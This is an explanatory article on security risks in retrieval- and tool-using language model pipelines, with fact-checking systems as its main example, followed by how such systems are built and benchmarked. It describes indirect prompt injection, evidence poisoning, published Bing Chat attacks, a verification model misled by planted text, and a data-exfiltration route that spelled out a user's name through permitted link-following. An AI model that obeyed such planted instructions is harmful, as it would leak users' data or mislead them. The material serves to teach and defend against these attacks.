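# Security risks of language model pipelines that use search, documents and tools, with fact-checking as the main example

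## How a language model pipeline works and where outside text enters it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. By itself, it can draw only on what it learned in training. Developers of research tools, office assistants and fact-checkers therefore usually place the model inside software that searches the web, opens documents, sends messages and has the model check its own drafts. A program that runs a language model through several steps in this way is called a pipeline, and a pipeline in which the model chooses the next step is called an agent.

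At each step, the software gives the model one stretch of text, called the context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever earlier steps have fetched from outside. Strangers wrote much of that outside material. An attacker who expects a pipeline to read a page can plant instructions in it, hoping the model will follow them (indirect prompt injection), or falsehoods, hoping the model will accept them as evidence (evidence poisoning). The effect of either attack depends on the steps the text passes through and on what the software lets the model do next.

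### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check whether the footbridge in Alderwick, an invented town, opened in 1931, and to email the finding to a colleague. At this point the context contains only the user's request and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer wrote and the software puts first.

To answer from sources, the pipeline uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages relevant to the question and places them in the context before the model answers. Long before anyone asks a question, software collects documents, cuts them into chunks and runs each chunk through an embedding model, which maps it to a vector (*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). A vector is a long list of numbers, and texts close in meaning get vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

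Outsiders can first introduce text when the software collects documents. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides a RAG system into eleven modules. It separates document collection from later processing because an attacker may have supplied the documents, which stay in storage. A false page about the bridge can sit there for months before anyone asks about it. Of the 38 attacks in the paper's catalogue, 12 enter at this stage. These figures count attacks published by researchers and don't show how often anyone attempts them.

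The user's sentence makes a poor search query, so the model rewrites it, perhaps to "Alderwick footbridge opening year". Some systems write several versions, search with each and merge the results. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a common merging method, reciprocal rank fusion, which favours passages that rank high in several of the lists.

Now the retriever compares the query with the stored chunks. In the usual scheme, set out in *MIRAGE* (2025), it computes the query's vector E(q) and measures its closeness to the vector E(d) of each document d, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

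$$\operatorname{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

Top-k retrieval passes the k documents with the highest scores to the model. For example, with vectors of two numbers instead of hundreds, a query at (3, 4) gives a document at (4, 3) a score of 24/25, or 0.96. A document at (0, 5) scores 0.8, and one at (4, −3) scores 0. If k is 2, the model receives only the first two. The score measures how close a document is to the query in topic and wording, not whether it is true or who wrote it.

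Many pipelines rank the candidates a second time. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) formalises a version in which a retriever ranks the whole collection, a reranker reorders the best candidates, and only the top k reach the model, which may base its answer on fewer still. A planted page has to get through each of these stages to affect the answer. An experiment that puts the hostile passage straight into the context skips retrieval and reranking, so it can measure what happens after them but not how often an attacker would get that far.

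The software then assembles the context by joining the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question. Nouyep and colleagues draw one trust boundary where documents enter the collection and another at this step, where passages enter the prompt. Joining the text offers no protection. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that this step treats all retrieved text uniformly, so it handles the town council's page and a prankster's page the same way. Developers can add labels and warnings, but these are also just text in the same context.

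A simple RAG system would answer at this point, but an agent may search again. In the cycle that *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes, the model starts each round with its earlier reasoning, its queries and the passages found so far. It writes a new query, the retriever searches with that query and the original question, and the model either answers or starts another round. This gives outside text a second kind of influence, because a page found in the first round can shape the second query and therefore which pages are found next. *KidnapRAG* (2026) studies an attacker who can only publish documents and uses them to steer the search from one step to the next.

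Suppose the search results show only a snippet, and the model needs the full page. It makes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, here a web address. Other software carries out the request and adds the page's text to the context. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives search, read and extract as a typical sequence, with each tool's output feeding the next call. Roitman also notes that an agent may process dozens of tool outputs in one task, any of which an attacker might control, whereas a plain chatbot reads mainly what its user types.

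Many pipelines add a verification step before the answer goes out. The software calls a model again, shows it the draft and the passages, and asks whether the passages support the draft. Fact-checking systems build much of their design around this comparison. The step catches careless errors, but the checking model reads the same outside text as the model that wrote the draft, so a passage that misled one can mislead the other. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a 2022 post by the programmer Simon Willison, describes an early example. Marco Buono had written a prompt that asked a model to judge whether another model's output was the product of an attack. The text being checked included a line addressed to the checking model, which then reported that no attack had happened. One example with a 2022 model is little evidence of failure rates today, but it shows that a checking model can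 also be attacked through the text it reads.

Finally, the assistant emails its finding to the colleague. If the colleague's own assistant reads incoming mail, the finding becomes outside text in that assistant's pipeline.

| Step | Text that enters the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | System prompt and request | The developer; the user; the author of anything the user pastes in |
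| Search query | A rewritten question | The model, under the influence of all it has read so far |
| Retrieval | The top-k passages | Anyone who can publish on the web or add to the collection |
| Tool call | Descriptions of tools, and their results | The tool's supplier; authors of the pages, files and emails it returns |
| Verification | The draft and the passages again | The model; the same outside authors |
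| Later sessions | Notes saved to memory | The user and the model; outside authors, if their text got into the notes |

The sources of text in a model's context deserve different levels of trust. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) ranks the developer as most trusted, followed by the operator who runs the system, the user, and finally the "environment", which covers web pages, files and tool results. Yet tool results typically enter the context with nothing to mark them as less trusted, and most agents in effect treat them as reliable. Chu calls this principal trust inversion and says it causes indirect prompt injection. In a pipeline that searches heavily, the least trusted sources can easily supply most of the text.

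### Orders and false facts

Willison proposed the term prompt injection in September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a sentence and instead followed the instructions in it. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

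In Goodside's examples, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. This is called direct prompt injection. It overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Willison distinguishes the two, however, because prompt injection depends on an application that mixes trusted and untrusted text.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions in material that a model is likely to read while working for someone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the attack by the capability it requires. NIST calls this capability resource control, meaning the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the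 victim, who is often the system's user.

Greshake and colleagues listed ways an attacker can get instructions into a language model's input. The attacker can publish a page and promote it in search rankings, email someone whose assistant reads their mail, put a comment in shared code, or get a user to paste a passage into a chat. The instructions need not be visible to people. In their tests, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat followed hidden text on a web page. A short instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

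The page about the Alderwick footbridge illustrates how this differs from evidence poisoning. The original page gives the bridge's length, mentions the ferry it replaced and correctly dates its opening to 1931. Someone then makes two altered copies of it.

The first copy keeps every fact and adds a line asking AI systems to end their answers with the word "marmalade". If the pipeline reads the line and complies, the user gets the correct year, followed by an unexplained "marmalade". This is a harmless example of indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats part of the text it is reading as a command.

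The second copy, an example of evidence poisoning, contains no such line and differs from the original only in giving 1913 as the year the bridge opened. A pipeline that retrieves this copy can work as designed, ignore all instructions in outside text, and quote its source accurately, yet still tell the user that the claim about 1931 is false.

Both copies have to get through retrieval, and one page could carry both changes, but they require different defences. A filter that looks for instructions could catch the first copy but not the second, where the only change is a wrong date. The only way to learn that the date is wrong is to compare it with other sources, which the attacker may also have written.

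Sources differ on where to draw this line. NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which makes sense if one sorts attacks by what the attacker must be able to do, since both require control of something the model will read. Chu lists corpus poisoning and injection through tool results separately, as attacks on different parts of the agent, and *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also treats them as distinct problems. Separating them is more useful for fact-checking, because a fact-checker's job is to weigh evidence, and a developer who had blocked every planted instruction would still have to deal with the planted dates.

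### What an attacker may want

An attacker aims to make the system give a wrong answer, take a wrong action, leak data or stop working. NIST calls the first two integrity violations, the third a privacy compromise and the fourth an availability breakdown. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated all four. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching pages, handling email and keeping notes, and fed it prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, by letting it read pages stored on their own computers, so that no real user would come across the instructions on those pages.

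Researchers got Bing Chat to give a wrong answer by having it deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize. In another test, they told it to avoid The New York Times as a source. Bing Chat also searched for material to justify the ban, and in one session it cited an article that had nothing to do with the newspaper's reliability. The presence of citations therefore doesn't guarantee that the sources support the answer.

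The wrong action was a kind of worm: a message contained instructions for the mock email assistant to send the same message to everyone in its user's address book, and other assistants might then read it. In the theft, the planted text contained instructions for Bing Chat to find out the user's real name, and the chatbot made friendly conversation until it could offer a link with the name in its address. To disable the system, the planted text had Bing Chat replace the letters in its search queries with look-alike characters, so the searches returned useless results. Sometimes Bing Chat still answered the original question and cited those irrelevant results.

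These demonstrations, on models from early 2023, show that the attacks can work. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. They reported that many of their instructions worked on the first attempt, but that injections against the programming assistant GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger applications.

Evidence poisoning can cause fewer kinds of harm than injected instructions. It directly produces wrong answers, and wrong actions when an action depends on the answer, as when an assistant pays an invoice to an account number it has just looked up. It could also quietly disable a fact-checker that withholds judgement whenever its sources conflict, since enough contradictory pages would keep it from judging anything. But stealing data usually requires an instruction, because a false date alone gives a model no reason to send someone's private mail to a stranger.

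### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that a pipeline must combine for an attacker to steal private data through it: access to the data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. When a pipeline has all three, an instruction in the untrusted content can direct the model to collect the private data and send it out (exfiltration).

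The Alderwick assistant meets all the conditions because it can read the user's mailbox, read web pages written by strangers, and send email. A mailbox tool alone can meet them, since anyone can email the user. Even if the assistant couldn't send email, it could still leak data through the web addresses it requests. If the model requests a page from the attacker's server and the address includes a line from the user's inbox, the server records that line even if the page doesn't exist. Data can leak the same way when an image loads or the user clicks a link.

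These conditions make data theft possible but not certain, because the model must still follow the attacker's instructions, and it may not do so every time. Removing any one condition blocks this route to the data regardless of what the model does, but it does not prevent attacks with other aims. For example, a fact-checker that reads only public pages and holds no private data has nothing to leak, but an attacker could still make it report that the bridge opened in 1913.

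Preventing data from leaking out is difficult in practice. According to the documentation of Anthropic's *web fetch tool*, which lets the Claude models open web pages, Claude may not compose web addresses itself and may fetch only those that the user has supplied or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results. In July 2026 Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul had got round such a rule in the Claude chat product, which keeps memories of a user's past conversations. Paul set up a site whose pages offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and asked visiting AI systems to find their user's profile by following the letters of the name. Every address came from a page that Claude had already fetched, so every request was allowed, and the order of the requests to Paul's server spelled out the answer. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped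 the tool in that product from following links found inside the pages it fetches.

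## How fact-checking pipelines are built

A fact-checker's design determines where an attacker could mislead it. A fact-checking pipeline takes in a claim and returns a verdict, a label such as "supported" or "refuted", along with a justification for that label. To do this, it breaks up the claim, searches for evidence, judges what it finds and combines the results. The developer fixes the order of these steps in some designs, while in others the model decides when to search again and when to stop.

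### From claim to justification

The first stage of a fact-checking pipeline takes a post, speech or article and picks out a claim that is worth checking and that evidence could support or contradict. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, call a claim check-worthy if it attracts public interest and can influence how people behave. Research systems mostly skip this stage, because researchers test them on claims that professional fact-checkers have already chosen. Requests from the public are messier. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 verification requests that users of the social platform X had addressed to its chatbot, Grok. A language model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. A pipeline that treats every request as sincere will therefore end up checking some jokes and taunts.

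The next stage splits the claim into smaller statements or questions that the system can check one at a time. "The Alderwick footbridge, which opened in 1931, replaced a ferry" contains two claims, and perhaps only one is true. Splitting goes wrong when a piece loses its context. For example, "it replaced a ferry" can't be checked by itself because it doesn't identify the bridge. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found this problem with the splitter from FActScore, a method for checking long answers. On general chatbot answers, it often produced remarks about the answer itself or statements with unexplained pronouns, so they used a different splitter to prepare their data.

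The system then turns each claim or question into search queries, sometimes using the evidence it already has. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) found in *FIRE* that models kept writing the same queries even when told to look for something new. One remedy was to stop searching once successive queries or results became very similar. In a test on 631 claims, one version of this rule cut spending on searches by about a third and left accuracy almost unchanged.

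Retrieval turns the queries into a short, ranked list of passages. Systems make many of their worst mistakes here, because they fail to find the evidence they need. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes a test in which one model judged 63 claims from *AVeriTeC*, a collection of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The model got 24 right with passages from a single search and 55 with "gold" evidence, meaning passages that human annotators had selected. The sample is small, but Chen and colleagues see the same gap across published results and also call retrieval a major bottleneck.

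*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that retrieves the top three web pages for each query but excludes major fact-checking sites and, when the claim's date is available, anything published later. These exclusions stop the system from copying the answer during a test. A checker in everyday use has no reason to follow them, since an existing fact-check may be the best evidence about an old hoax, though a new claim may not have one. DEFAME also doesn't rate the reliability of its sources, relying instead on their variety and on the search engine's own checks of which sites deserve trust.

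Once it has passages, the system judges what they show about each claim or question. Many systems choose among four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the last two. Evidence conflicts when credible, directly relevant sources support both sides and nothing settles the matter. "Not enough information" means that the evidence doesn't justify any other label, not that the claim is false. Models often confuse similar labels. When Braun and colleagues examined 119 of DEFAME's mistakes, the most common problem was confusion between labels such as "refuted" and "misleading". DEFAME also muddled numbers and sometimes judged too early, for instance by accepting a photograph's caption after finding a different photograph that matched it.

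If the system has split the claim, it must now combine the separate judgements into one verdict. Some designs apply a rule to the labels, while others have a model read all the answers together. Either kind can wrongly give equal weight to answers that differ in importance.

The last stage writes a justification from the verdict and the evidence. In DEFAME, the model does this after choosing the verdict, by summarising its working notes and adding links. A justification can read well even when no evidence supports it. People who rated reports on 36 claims found DEFAME's no more coherent than those of a model that had done no searching, though they thought DEFAME justified its verdicts better. Deployed systems often leave out sources. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave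 no evidence.

Detailed justifications help readers check an answer, but an attacker can also use them to work out which evidence a planted passage should contradict, as He, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Fact2Fiction*.

### One claim in two designs

He and colleagues also give an example of what splitting a claim can achieve: "Sean Connery refused to be in an Apple commercial in a letter." In the letter, supposedly from 1998, the actor rudely turns down Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs. *Fake Sean Connery letter to Steve Jobs spreads* (O'Rourke, 2020), a fact-check for the American site PolitiFact, traced it to Scoopertino, a satirical site that makes up stories about Apple. Scoopertino published the letter in 2011, and Business Insider was among those that mistook it for a real one. After Connery died in October 2020, people shared the letter on Facebook without mentioning that it was fake.

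A simple design searches with the claim itself, takes the five passages closest to it in wording and asks a model for a verdict. The verdict therefore depends heavily on which passages the search returns. Pages that repeat the story use much the same words as the claim, so they are likely to rank high. Suppose the five passages include a news article that took the letter seriously and nothing that exposes it. With no evidence against the letter or the article, the model may well answer "supported". One passage from O'Rourke's article could change the result.

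A decomposing design first turns the claim into questions, then searches separately for each. One question, given by He and colleagues, is what type of source first published the story. Two others, added here for illustration, might be whether Connery wrote to Jobs and whether Apple planned an advertisement with him. The question about the source leads to Scoopertino, which describes itself as an imaginary news organisation.

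The system still has to combine the answers correctly. Articles that repeated the hoax as fact would support a "yes" to both of the illustrative questions, since Scoopertino's story included a planned Christmas advertisement as well as the letter. Even if a third question revealed the story's satirical origin, a majority vote would support the claim by two to one. The model has to discount the other two answers because of that origin. Splitting the claim into questions gives the system more chances to find the decisive fact, but doesn't guarantee that any question will cover it.

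### Fixed steps and flexible searches

In the most predictable designs, the developer sets every step in advance. The organisers of a contest based on AVeriTeC gave competitors one such pipeline as a starting point. According to *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), it writes queries, searches, selects sentences and turns them into question-and-answer pairs. It then ranks the pairs, judges the claim against each one and combines the labels. The AIC CTU entry treated the whole task as simple RAG. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes the later contest's task as retrieval, optional question writing and a verdict. Fixed steps make costs easy to predict and mistakes easy to trace, but if the only search misses the evidence, the system cannot search again.

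InFact, which won the 2024 contest, writes its sub-questions at the start and answers them one after another. For each question, a model chooses search queries and adapts them as needed. The system then combines the answers. This design is partly due to the contest, whose organisers scored entries in part on how closely their question-and-answer pairs matched reference pairs. Braun and colleagues adapted DEFAME to produce such pairs, and this version became InFact. The two versions were about equally accurate on the contest's development claims.

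In DEFAME, the model looks at the claim and plans which tools to use, rather than drawing up a fixed list of questions. The four tools are web search, image search, reverse image search (which finds other pages showing the same picture) and a tool that estimates where a photograph was taken. The software runs the chosen tools, and the model summarises the useful results, reasons about them and picks a verdict. If it picks "not enough information", the system returns to the planning stage, for up to three rounds in all. A final stage writes the justification.

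Braun and colleagues give the example of a picture said to show Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after a shooting. Reverse image and web searches found reports from several news outlets confirming the event. The location tool suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave that result little weight and reached the right verdict. Using different kinds of tools can therefore help, as long as the model can judge which result is more reliable. Repeating the cycle also improved accuracy, which fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the test, when DEFAME was limited to one round. However, as with other agents that search repeatedly, a false statement in an early summary can influence later searches.

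In FIRE, the model chooses after each search between answering and searching again. Xie and colleagues write the choice as

$$f(c,E,k)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if the model is confident}\\ q & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

where c is the claim, E the evidence so far, k what the model learned in training, a an answer and q a new search query. E is empty at the start, so the model can answer a familiar claim without searching at all. If it reaches a set limit on searches, it must give a verdict from what it has. Earlier systems either wrote a batch of questions at once or, like Google DeepMind's SAFE, made a fixed number of searches before judging. Compared with such systems, FIRE cut the average cost of running models by a factor of 7.6 and of searching by 16.5, with slightly better accuracy.

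FIRE's stopping rule depends on how reliable the model's confidence is. Xie and colleagues found that models were sometimes overconfident, and tried requiring at least one or two searches before an answer. Whether to require a search is a difficult choice for a security-minded developer, because an answer from memory can't be affected by a newly planted page but also can't take account of recent news.

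More searching doesn't always help. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* describes tests in which a FIRE-style agent asked for a second search on about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims. It got 30 of the 63 right, compared with 24 with a single search. On 55 claims about climate, it got 31 right, compared with 33 with a single search. Differences this small could be due to chance. The agent also received eight passages in its second round instead of three, so the extra text may explain some of the improvement on AVeriTeC.

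The systems above use general-purpose models that follow written instructions. Wang and colleagues instead trained a small model, OpenFC, to decide at each turn whether to search, visit a page or stop with a verdict. It reasons about what it has found before each decision, and can make up to 30 tool calls. When it visits a page, another model reads the text and returns a summary focused on what OpenFC was looking for. This adds one more model that a hostile page could mislead.

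Wang and colleagues trained OpenFC in two parts. In the first, they had a larger model investigate claims while GPT-5.1, a stronger model, reviewed each step from the second onward and corrected it where necessary. They kept 4,361 investigations that reached the correct verdict with more than three tool calls, and trained OpenFC to imitate them.

The second part used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues chose claims that the model had got wrong at least once in three tries. A correct verdict earned 1 point and correctly formatted output earned 0.05. There was also a bonus of up to 0.15 for economy, which shrank as the number of tool calls t grew:

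$$w = \min\left\{1,\,2^{-\lfloor (t-t_{\min})/2\rfloor}\right\}$$

w is the fraction of the bonus that an attempt receives, and t_min is the fewest calls used in any correct attempt at the same claim, counting only attempts with more than three calls. The brackets mean rounding down. If t_min is 5, an attempt with 9 calls gets a quarter of the bonus. Attempts with three calls or fewer get none, so the model can't earn it by stopping early. The score doesn't directly reward choosing reliable sources, so OpenFC can learn to discount a bad source only if doing so leads to correct verdicts on the training claims.

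*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) describes an agent that chooses its tools according to the type of claim. It normally begins with a web search. For claims about research, it adds one or both of two scholarly search tools, and for claims about computation, it can run code. Checking whether a number is prime, for example, requires no web page, so nobody can mislead the agent about it by publishing one. After at most eight rounds, the agent returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", with a confidence score and a label for its type of source.

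The model, rather than a formula, decides when to answer "uncertain". It gave that answer for 6 of 95 claims in Yang's test, and in 5 of those cases its evidence came from the category that covers web pages, news and forums. Yang takes this as a sign of caution about weak sources, but the evidence for that is weak because the agent relied on the same category for most of the claims on which it reached a verdict. The category is also so broad that a national newspaper and an anonymous forum post get the same label.

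| Design | What determines the searches | When searching stops | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | The claim | After one search | Usually the four labels above |
| InFact | Sub-questions written at the start | When the system has worked through the questions | Supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence |
| DEFAME | A new plan in each round | At a definite verdict, or after three rounds | Depends on the test |
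| FIRE | The claim and the evidence so far | When the model is confident, or at a set limit | True, false |
| OpenFC | A model trained to choose the next step | At a verdict, with at most 30 tool calls | Supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough information |
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | The type of claim and the evidence so far | At a verdict, with at most eight rounds | Confirmed, refuted, uncertain |

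### Checking a model's own answers

The same methods can check what a language model writes. A short biography from a chatbot may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits such an answer into "atomic" claims, each stating a single fact. It then looks for evidence on each claim and reports the percentage of claims that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 15 of an answer's 20 claims, the answer scores 75%.

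That number depends on several choices. The version that Becker and colleagues used didn't count claims that the checker couldn't decide, and it treated a refusal to answer as fully supported. One of their models refused 252 of 500 requests for biographies. In the biographies it did write, 56.2% of the claims had support, but its overall score was 76.4%. The model had become more cautious, and this raised its score, as being right did.

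The choice of evidence also determines who could interfere with the check. For the biographies, Becker and colleagues used only each person's Wikipedia page, so an attacker would have to change that page. For another set of questions they used Google Search, so anyone who can get a page into the results could interfere. They also used this kind of check to prepare training data, removing unsupported claims from a model's answers before training on the rest. False evidence at that stage could do lasting harm, because the model might learn the falsehood.

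### Checkers in public use

People already ask general chatbots about claims and read the AI summaries that appear above search results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries, but the search summaries did worse. Several models gave the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) misinformation when it asked about false claims circulating online, even though it had already published checks of those claims.

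On X, users can check a post publicly by tagging Grok in a reply and asking whether the post is true. An answer usually appears underneath within seconds. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and a similar bot from the search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Their own data, a 10% sample of requests containing certain phrases, suggests that Grok received roughly 480,000 such requests in January and February 2026.

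For most of these posts, Grok's reply is the only correction that readers can easily see. X also has Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate, but *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 4.9% of 69,157 posts on which users had called for Grok received any. X displays a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, a safeguard that Grok's replies lack.

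AI systems now write many of these notes too. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one and ran it on X for three months. Once enough users have flagged a post as potentially misleading, their pipeline searches the web and X for evidence. If it judges the evidence strong enough to justify a note, it writes one, filters it for quality and submits it. It wrote 1,614 notes, and raters from across the political spectrum judged them more favourably than human-written notes on the same posts. The ratings measure how helpful people found the notes, which can differ from whether the notes were correct. Li and Bakker studied their own system partly because outsiders can't see how the other AI writers work.

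R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI accounts, which wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18% of their notes, more than twice the rate for notes by people. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes that X displayed, according to the publication Indicator. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes a feature X has been testing that lets volunteers request a first draft from an AI. Because so few systems write so many notes, if one of them relied on a false source, the error could reach many readers unless the human raters noticed it.

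## How fact-checking pipelines are tested for accuracy

To measure a fact-checker's accuracy, researchers give it claims that people have already judged and count how often it reaches the same verdict. The result depends on which claims they choose, what evidence the system can read and what they count as correct. DEFAME, InFact and OpenFC were all tested on AVeriTeC, a set of such claims. The winning score in a contest based on AVeriTeC fell from 63% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, after the organisers changed the claims, the rules and the scoring.

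### From Wikipedia sentences to real claims

Later tests followed the pattern of FEVER, which James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018. People wrote its claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering those sentences to produce false claims. A system has to find the Wikipedia passages that support or refute each claim, and its verdict counts only if it finds them. Because all the evidence comes from one closed collection, a program can check the passages by looking for an exact match. But journalists rarely check reworded Wikipedia sentences, so a good result on FEVER is weak evidence of how a system would handle real rumours.

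*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) used real claims instead. The team started with 8,000 articles by professional fact-checkers and ended with 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. One annotator took the main claim from an article and added any missing context. A second used the article and a web search to turn the fact-check into questions and answers, gave a source for each answer, and chose one of the usual four labels. Here, "conflicting evidence" also covers cherry-picking, meaning true claims that mislead by leaving something out. A third annotator saw only the claim, questions and answers, and chose a label. If the two labels differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps, and if they differed again, the team discarded the claim.

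This procedure removes claims whose recorded evidence doesn't justify the label, but some doubt about the labels remains. When other annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, their agreement on the verdict was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even an ideal fact-checker would therefore disagree with some of the recorded labels.

The training set contains the oldest 3,068 claims, the development set contains the next 500, and the test set, whose labels are hidden, contains the latest 1,000. Most of the claims are false because journalists mostly pick doubtful claims to check. In the development set, 61% of claims are refuted, 24.4% are supported, 7.6% have conflicting evidence and 7% lack enough evidence. Researchers can see the development labels while they adjust their systems, so results on that set may overstate accuracy.

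Because web pages change and search engines charge for access, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) stored an average of 955 documents for each claim in the 2024 contest, as described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. They found the documents by searching Google with queries based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers. They also changed names, dates and events in the queries to bring in plausible but irrelevant pages, and added every page the annotators had cited.

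Testing on a stored collection is inexpensive and repeatable, but it is easier than searching the open web because the collection always contains the right page. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), searching with the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of 20 claims. The number rose to 9 when questions written by a model were added, 16 with the annotators' questions, and 19 with the full procedure for building the collection.

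### Evidence from the future

Evidence leakage occurs when a test gives a system information that it wouldn't have had when the claim appeared. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses the example of the claim that people had manufactured COVID-19 in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 but allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. A system that checks the claim today can use what people have written since, either from pages it retrieves or from its training data.

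Pages published after a claim are hard to exclude from tests. The AVeriTeC annotators used a search tool restricted to pages from before the claim, but it relied on Google's estimates of publication dates. In the 2024 contest, the stored documents for some claims included professional fact-checks of those same claims, and the organisers later removed these fact-checks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some sites had updated old pages, and others displayed links to newer stories beside the old ones.

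Lu and Setiawan estimated how much evidence published after a claim helps on AVeriTeC. They dated the evidence where they could and tested Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, on 2,513 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". It got 78.2% right with only evidence dated before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. Hindsight explains only part of this difference, because for 54% of the claims they found no evidence they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read when limited to earlier evidence. On the remaining claims the difference was 3.1 percentage points. Even that may overstate the effect, because they left pages they couldn't date out of the earlier evidence.

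Researchers tested whether Qwen relied on memory by giving it claims without evidence, then replacing names, places and dates with placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. GPT-2-XL, whose training text ended in 2017, before almost all the claims, showed no such fall. This suggests that Qwen had recognised many true claims by remembering the events. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL is a weak model that did worse than answering "refuted" every time would have.

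Testing on newer claims reduces this problem until developers train newer models. In a 2026 contest on claims that combine text and images, only 22 test claims appeared after January 2025, when the training data for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026). When a checker examines a new rumour, the outcome is not in its training data and later articles do not yet exist, so few other pages may compete with an attacker's.

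### Scoring verdicts and evidence

Label accuracy is the share of claims that get the right label. On the AVeriTeC development set, a program that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 61%. Macro-F1 exposes this trick by giving each label equal weight. For each label, precision P is the share of the system's uses of that label that are right, and recall R is the share of claims with that label that the system finds. The two combine as

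$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro-F1 is the average over the labels. For the program that always answers "refuted", P is 0.61 and R is 1, so F1 is about 0.76 for that label and 0 for the other three. Its macro-F1 is only 0.19.

Neither measure accounts for the evidence. The AVeriTeC score counts a verdict only if the label is right and the evidence reaches a cutoff. Suppose a system gives the right label to 350 of 500 claims, and its evidence reaches the cutoff for 280 of those. Its accuracy is 70%, but its AVeriTeC score is 56%. The system may have guessed the other 70 verdicts, recalled them from memory, or based them on good evidence that the annotators hadn't used.

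In the original protocol, a program compares the system's first ten question-and-answer pairs with the annotators' pairs. It uses METEOR, a measure of similar wording, and matches the pairs in the way that gives the highest total:

$$u=\frac{1}{|Y|}\max_X\sum_{\hat y}\sum_{y\in Y} f(\hat y,y)\,X(\hat y,y)$$

Y is the set of the annotators' pairs, and f is the METEOR similarity between a system pair ŷ and an annotator pair. X is 1 if the program matches those two pairs to each other and 0 otherwise. The evidence passes if u is at least 0.25.

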